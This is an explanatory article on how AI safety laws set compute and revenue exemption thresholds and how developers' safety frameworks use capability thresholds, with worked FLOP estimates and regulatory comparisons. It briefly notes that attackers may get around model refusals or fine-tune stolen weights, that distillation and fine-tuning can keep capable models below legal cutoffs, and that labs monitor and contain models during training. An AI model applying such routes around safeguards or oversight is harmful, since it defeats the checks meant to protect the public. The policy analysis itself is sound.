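# Exemptions for smaller AI models in safety regulation: how the cutoffs are set and whether they last

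## What does a size threshold in an AI law exempt?

The main laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) exempt models and companies below a size threshold from some or all of the duties that apply above it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) for the ones that took the most computation to train. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026, also set a computation threshold and add a test of the developer's revenue. The exemption is broader under some of these laws than others, and the rest of the legal system still applies to exempt models and companies.

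### Measuring a model by its training compute

A developer trains a model by feeding it a large amount of data while computers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. These adjustments take arithmetic steps, usually floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the total number of steps is the model's training compute. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares training compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

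The total is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 chips running for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and ten times as many to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. In practice it would need more, because chips do not run at full speed throughout training.

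Developers can also estimate the total from the design of the model. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gives the usual formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, including repeat passes over the same data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

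Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, and another with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The 70-billion-parameter model falls below both the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26. The 405-billion-parameter model took almost four times the EU threshold to train, but its developer would have to use about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the American one.

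The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time and need a different count. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin doesn't affect the result for the two models above, but it could for a model estimated at 9 × 10^24.

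Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. In the EU, a developer should count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), and the generation of private synthetic data, including data it discarded. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on a larger "parent" model's outputs so that it keeps much of the parent's ability, the developer may also leave out the compute that trained the parent. A distilled model can therefore fall well below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model well above it.

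California also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually uses about 1 percent as much compute. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If so, both ways of counting miss most of that gain.

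### Full exemptions, lighter duties and presumptions

*California SB 53* (2025) fully exempts a developer that has never trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), citing the law firm Cooley, reports the same threshold for New York's amended RAISE Act. California's exemption depends partly on the company and partly on the model. Once a developer has one model over the threshold, the law protects its safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones. But the company still has no duty to report a safety incident that involves only its smaller models.

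Among developers of models above the 10^26 threshold, California imposes fewer duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is $500 million or less. Such a developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A developer with higher revenue must also write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these higher-revenue developers, so the statute itself sets no fine for a smaller firm that fails to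 meet its publishing and reporting duties.

The EU's lighter tier starts at a much lower threshold. The European Commission usually regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must then keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

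Above 10^25, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms that come with the most advanced models), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 70-billion-parameter model is at 63 times the lower threshold, so in the EU it is exempt from these additional duties but, unless it is open-source, from no others. Many models fall between the two thresholds. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 when the guidelines came out in July 2025. Rijo reports that Epoch had counted 33 above 10^25 a month earlier.

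Both EU numbers are also less strict than they appear. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, training compute above 10^25 creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the provider notifies the European Commission, it can try to rebut the presumption with test results and other evidence, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission's view is that the risk remains and the safeguards are part of managing it.

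Models are compared with the most advanced ones of the day, so the same amount of compute makes a weaker case for regulation over time. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. If he is about right, a provider that gave notice of a new 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP model at the end of 2026 would seem to have a reasonable chance of rebutting the presumption.

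The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be general-purpose. California's 10^26 threshold is a definition, so it allows no such exceptions.

| Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties | No duties for the model |
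| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No duties for the model |
| Any general-purpose model above the US line | More than 10^26 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Lighter duties; full duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

### Law that applies at any size

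SB 53 relieves nobody of duties under other laws. The Commission's guidelines, too, concern only the AI Act and do not change liability law. Under product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product. Courts may disagree about whether a given AI model is a product, but the answer does not depend on how much compute went into it. Similarly, a medical device, a car or a toy must meet the safety rules for that product, whatever the size of the software inside it.

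Much of the AI Act applies according to what a system is for, and the rules described here have no compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment tool that filters and ranks job candidates, which is "high-risk" if its scores are the main input to the decision. In that case, its provider will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. The duties to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes have applied since August 2026. A ban on systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect for existing providers on 2 December 2026.

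Sexton cites the Take It Down Act, a US federal law that makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, whatever tool produced them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that even the draft federal package that would suspend state laws on how developers build AI models would leave general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes in force.

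These laws address much of the everyday harm that a small model might do, but they are poorly suited to catastrophic harm. Liability law compensates victims after the injury, and the high-risk rules depend on the purpose that the provider declares, which would not be weapon design. A developer below the threshold therefore mainly escapes the duty to look for dangerous abilities in advance and report them to a public authority. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds as a first filter, accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and think that other regulation only partly addresses the problem.

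### Four ways in which a regime can tighten

A law with a size threshold can become stricter in four ways, and only some of them take an exemption away from anyone.

**Explicit lowering** means reducing the threshold number in the law. If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the 405-billion-parameter model would lose its exemption as soon as the change took effect, even though the model had not changed. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

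**Coverage growth** requires no decision, because the threshold stays fixed while training runs get larger (a later section gives the rates) and more of them exceed it. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would come under California's rules if it used three times as much compute for its next model. The older model would still be exempt, but the company would be covered, so this kind of exemption is temporary for a firm that intends to keep up with its competitors.

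**Designation** removes the exemption one model at a time. The Commission can place a model below the 10^25 threshold under the systemic-risk duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, include test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model, but this alone does not decide designation. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. Sexton notes that the California and New York laws contain no equivalent power.

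**Heavier duties** for developers above the threshold do not change which models are exempt. The EU's systemic-risk duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers of models above the 10^25 threshold then faced enforcement, while models below it gained no systemic-risk duties. The EU's 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, powers to investigate, inspect and impose periodic penalties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but they did not change the threshold. If a law has a lighter tier of duties for smaller firms, however, adding duties to that tier removes part of those firms' exemption.

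One worry is that the exemption will not last. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), Sacks wrote that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The opposite worry is that the exemption will last too long. California's legislators expressed a version of this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

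## How were the compute, spending and revenue cutoffs chosen?

Lawmakers wanted to cover models that could do large-scale harm, but developers have no way to directly measure how dangerous a model will be before they build it. Lawmakers therefore used training compute as a proxy, and some added the developer's spending or revenue. The European Commission published a calculation for one of the cutoffs. For most of the others, the legal texts give little more than the number, and the best evidence of why lawmakers chose it comes from the models and proposals that existed at the time.

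### Why regulators count compute

Heim and Koessler link training compute to danger in several steps. As compute grows, a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts data, falls along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, such as writing code. A more capable model could do more harm, because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and because more people come to rely on it.

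Training compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities, and those abilities are only loosely related to harm. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a time, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and much of their case for using it is practical.

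One advantage of a compute cutoff is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Companies do this anyway, because they have to reserve thousands of chips. The EU relies on these estimates when it requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which may be long before training ends. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, or count its users until it is released.

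Compute is also a single number. The European Commission points out that it combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data, so a regulator doesn't need a separate threshold for each. It is fairly hard to game, too. A developer could make a model score badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but with the same training methods it can't cut the compute much without losing ability. (Better methods do allow this, which is the subject of a later section.)

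Outsiders can check the compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the model's design or data. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centers, because no separate company holds the records.

Compute costs money, so a compute threshold exempts most small developers without lawmakers having to define them. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and left out salaries and experiments, so the real costs would have been higher. Few university groups could pay even $7 million for a single run.

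Regulators could track danger more closely by testing models for dangerous abilities, estimating the risk itself, or calculating "effective compute", which adjusts total training compute for improvements in training methods. All three are much harder to do, and tests of ability come too late to decide who must take precautions during training.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. Under their scheme, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The results determine which safeguards the model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and conducts a fuller study only if it does.

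The reasoning is that a rough measure is enough to trigger light duties, but burdensome ones should depend on a more precise measure. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, but would let developers drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They also think stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

Heim and Koessler's scheme deals well with the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can stop after some testing. It deals less well with the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has a duty to run the tests that would reveal the danger. The scheme therefore depends on setting the threshold low enough or adding another way to find such models.

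The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler accept part of this but reply that she overlooks the thresholds' purpose, which is to act as a filter. A filter can be useful even if it predicts risk badly for individual models, as long as most of the models it excludes are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models a given threshold would miss.

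The laws follow the first-filter advice to different degrees. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 mainly required reports. The EU requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them, and Heim and Koessler hoped that the Act's codes of practice would make the exact measures depend on test results. California's unsuccessful 2024 bill, SB 1047, went further than Heim and Koessler advise. Before training began, a developer above its thresholds would have needed the ability to shut the model down completely.

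### 10^26 in the United States

Heim and Koessler describe three levels at which a regulator could set a compute threshold, with ranges for mid-2024: above the most advanced existing models (10^26 to 10^27 operations), level with them (10^25 to 10^26), or below them (10^24 to 10^25). A higher threshold targets the models whose abilities are hardest to predict, while a lower one leaves a margin of safety but covers more models that will turn out to be harmless.

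When the American and European cutoffs were being discussed, the most advanced model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) uses an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26, about five times that estimate. Companies with models above it had to tell the government about their planned and current training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model behave dangerously). As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold. The drafters therefore seem to have targeted the next generation of models and exempted existing ones.

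The section of the order that sets the 10^26 cutoff, printed in the Federal Register (2023), does not explain the number. The drafters meant it as a placeholder, to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was also told to update regularly. The same section required the owners of very large computing clusters to report them, starting at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The two cutoffs at least fit together, since anyone who could train a reportable model in less time would also have had to report the cluster.

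Earlier proposals differed by a factor of a thousand. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND suggested that developers report training runs above 10^27, while his colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wanted a moratorium on larger models, would have started it at 10^24. All of these numbers are powers of ten. The people who proposed them were choosing an order of magnitude, and nothing in the executive order suggests that its drafters had evidence for 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25.

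President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state lawmakers kept its number. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model using the order's wording, "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and gives no separate derivation. It directs the state's Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules when recommending updates, so consistency with other rules is one of its stated aims.

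### A lower threshold for biology

The order had a second compute threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Such a model might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialized biological tools need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. The order's biological threshold was 1,000 times lower than its general one, so it was stricter than that ratio alone would suggest. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one existing model exceeded the biological threshold.

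This threshold has a weaker scientific basis than the general one. Heim and Koessler say that researchers have not established scaling laws for biological tools, and that data quality matters much more for these tools than for chatbots. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Biological tools are also cheap enough to train that many groups could exceed a low threshold, which removes much of the practical advantage of counting compute.

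The order's lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which created another problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and still avoid the lower threshold by including more data of other kinds. Only the general threshold of 10^26 would then apply, and the model would need far less compute than that. An inspector would also have trouble checking what share of the training data was biological. SB 53 has no separate threshold for biology.

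### 10^25 in the European Union

The EU's lawmakers wanted to include the leading models of the day, and they set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Google's Gemini Ultra was also above it, by outside estimates. By July 2024 one developer, Inflection, had officially reported a model above the threshold. Outside analysts had identified a few such models, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more.

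The EU's threshold of 10^25 has a clearer reference point than the American one, because a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4, the best-known example of what lawmakers had in mind. But bargaining may also have affected the number. Pistillo and colleagues, citing press reports from the final weeks of negotiations in 2023, say the figure might have come down from one above 10^26. If so, the negotiators considered the same range as the Americans but settled on the lower end. The tenfold difference between the EU and the United States would then reflect a choice about whether to cover existing models, rather than a disagreement about how compute relates to risk.

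A regulator could also defend the lower number as a margin for improvements made after the main training run. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that these improvements can be equivalent to using up to 30 times more training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for such future gains by setting a threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would. Neither group claims that the EU's negotiators reasoned this way.

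### 10^23 and one third: the Commission's calculations

The Commission published much more of its reasoning for the lower EU threshold, the 10^23 FLOP above which it usually treats a model as general-purpose. It started from the AI Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission then had to turn "a large amount of data" into a number.

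It estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The results ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and seven of the eight were at or above 10^23. Using the 6 × P × D formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

The compute threshold only loosely matches the preamble's test of a billion parameters. The largest model in the sample, with 3.8 billion parameters, meets that test but falls below the threshold because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, fails the test but exceeds the threshold because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

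The threshold is the best-documented number in this field, but it also depended heavily on which models the Commission compared. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, records that the spring 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, ten times lower than the final figure. The Commission's reference list then included several models below 10^23. The Commission later removed them because universities and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover.

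The Commission also decided that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it must use one third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

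The Commission made the test a proportion because training a large model on a given set of new data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently. It gives less support for choosing one third, saying only that it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. In practice, one third is generous to modifiers. Apart from one small robotics model, the most compute Heim and Koessler had seen used for fine-tuning was about 14 percent of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few companies may meet the test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

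### Testing the company's size

A compute threshold exempts small developers only while compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. As the price falls, smaller and smaller firms can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A lawmaker who wants to keep exempting small firms can raise the compute threshold or add a test of the company's resources.

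California's legislature first tried a spending test. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have covered a model only if training it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill priced compute at the average market rate for renting it, so a company that owned its chips could not claim a lower cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have had its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That compute cutoff is 30 percent of the 10^26 threshold, close to the proportion the European Commission chose a year later.

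The $100 million cutoff was a round number, but it was close to the price of the threshold amount of compute. Heim and Koessler give a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, and the Commission assumes in its examples that the chip achieves half of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. On those figures, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $101 million. At these prices, the spending test would have exempted almost no developer above the compute threshold. It would have exempted more as compute prices fell. If the price halved, a developer could have used about 2 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, ignoring a small annual adjustment for inflation.

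Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The legislature's later bill, SB 53, replaced the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, describes all three as enacted laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

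The legislature included a revenue test in SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and to apply the heavier duties to "well-resourced" developers, but it gave no calculation for the $500 million cutoff. At the 2024 prices above, one training run of 10^26 operations would have cost a company at that cutoff roughly 14 to 20 percent of a year's revenue. A company well below it could hardly have paid for such a run without investors.

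Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer knows before it starts training whether it counts as large. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a big company from escaping the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The legislature told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, two of the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute.

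A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. It can be a poor guide even to whether the company can afford to comply, because money from investors is not revenue. A start-up that had raised $2 billion, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $40 million last year would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, and would not need a plan for catastrophic risks. Under SB 1047 it would have had the full set of duties, because the training run would have cost about $300 million at 2024 prices.

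The effect of a company-size test also depends on how a law combines it with the compute threshold. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both the compute and spending thresholds before any duties applied, so the spending test could exempt a developer completely. In SB 53, low revenue only reduces a developer's duties. Neither design would cover a wealthy company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

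### The thresholds compared

| Law or proposal | Measure and number | Who is exempt | From which duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, general threshold | Training compute above 10^26 | Developers of smaller models | Reporting on training, security and red-team results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological threshold | Training compute above 10^23, mainly on biological sequences | Developers of smaller biological models | The same reports | Revoked January 2025 |
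| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute above 10^25, as a presumption | Providers of smaller models, unless the Commission designates them | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | In force; the Commission can enforce it |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Training compute above 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Providers of most smaller or narrower models | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data | Commission guidance, not legally binding |
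| EU guidelines, modified models | More than one third of the original training compute | Companies that make smaller changes | A provider's duties for the modified model | Commission guidance, not legally binding |
| California SB 1047 | Training compute above 10^26 and cost above $100 million | Developers below either number | All of the bill's duties for covered models, including shutdown ability, safety plan and audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
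| California SB 53, compute | Training compute above 10^26 | Developers with no such model | All of its duties for frontier developers | In force |
| California SB 53, revenue | Annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers at or below that figure | Catastrophic-risk plan and summaries of internal risk assessments | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute above 10^26; annual revenue above $500 million | Developers below the compute threshold; those with lower revenue | All frontier-model duties; those that apply only to large developers | Enacted; amended March 2026 |
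| Illinois SB 315 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with lower revenue | Those that apply only to large developers | Enacted |

### A cheap but capable model under each rule

Suppose that a firm with $20 million in annual revenue trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute costs about $1.3 million. Suppose also that the model turns out to give expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

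The firm has no duties under California's SB 53, because its model used about one-fiftieth of the threshold amount of compute. The same compute threshold exempts it in New York, and its revenue is far below the cutoff for large developers in all three states. SB 1047 would have exempted it on both compute and cost. Executive Order 14110 would also have exempted it if the firm had trained the model mostly on ordinary text. If the training data had been mostly gene and protein sequences, the firm would have had to report to the government, because the model's training compute would have been 19 times the biological threshold.

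In the EU, the model's training compute is well above the 10^23 cutoff, so the firm has the basic duties of a general-purpose provider, but it doesn't have to test whether the model can help with weapons. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk if it learned what the model can do, but the firm doesn't have to tell it. Under the current guidelines, a firm must notify the Commission only if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 or if the firm makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

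The result barely changes if the firm uses distillation to copy the abilities of a larger model. Only the compute that the larger model used to generate private training data counts toward the firm's total. At two operations per parameter per token, a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, which would bring the firm's total to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger model would have to generate all 10 trillion tokens for the total to reach 10^25 FLOP.

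The firm could also start from someone else's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If it fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model with 10^24 operations, it uses less than 3 percent of the original compute and does not become a provider in the EU. It would not be a frontier developer in California either, even if the original model were above 10^26, because SB 53 counts only the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. SB 1047 would have required the developer of an original model above the bill's thresholds to explain in its safety plan how its tests covered later modifications, including fine-tuning.

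## How do developers decide which of their own models need full safeguards?

The firm with the 32-billion-parameter model in the previous section escaped nearly every duty because no law required it to check what the model could do. The leading developers do check their models, under safety policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

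All three companies require extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, however much compute went into it. OpenAI handles legal compliance separately. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, uses the legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

### From a harm to a safeguard

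A developer sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a disaster. One such disaster in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an attack with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then asks what stops people from carrying out such an attack today, and whether a model could supply what they lack.

There are two thresholds, each based on a different kind of attacker. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon, which they lack the know-how to do alone. A well-funded team with recent PhDs may have that know-how, but to develop a new weapon it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace that specialist and the new weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

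Then the developer tests the model. A model that refuses to discuss weapons can look as if it lacks information about them, but an attacker might get around the refusals or steal the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore required tests on versions that had not been trained to refuse and had been fine-tuned in ways an attacker realistically could.

The result determines which safeguards a model gets. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises automated filters that block help with weapons, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, and security against theft. It calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

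Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The burden of proof was on the developer, as it is when a provider tries to rebut the EU's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP.

Some abilities, such as automating AI research, are harder to define. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for this ability if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If compute and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, so a year at double the pace would bring growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

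OpenAI tracks three areas of ability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), including cybersecurity and, as a single area, biology and chemistry. When it announced that version, OpenAI said it had reduced the levels in each area to two, High and Critical.

### Claude Opus 5.5: one threshold crossed, one not

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and described it as its most capable generally available model. In its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries of its tests, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

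The CB-1 decision was a precaution. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" treated as able to help a novice build a weapon. It did not claim to have shown that Opus 5.5 could do this. When discussing one of the earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

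For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to use the model for advanced weapons work. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers after relying on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a scarce specialist.

Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than some other models that it treats as CB-1, such as Claude Opus 5, limiting access to biology research abilities that people could use for good or harm. This resembles what Anthropic plans under its policy for a model that crosses CB-2. The broader safeguards reduce the harm that could result if Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below CB-2, which matters because these judgments have become less certain. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the earlier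 Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical model

OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said the evidence was preliminary but made work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent.

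After more tests, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, the first time it had given a model this classification. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

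OpenAI still released Astra two days after the classification, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might block some legitimate work.

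A compute count would have shown OpenAI only that Astra was a large model. The tests identified which ability needed safeguards, so the company could restrict that ability and sell access to the model's other abilities. It is less clear how strong the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 framework's sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they set no level of assurance.

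### Which models get the full tests?

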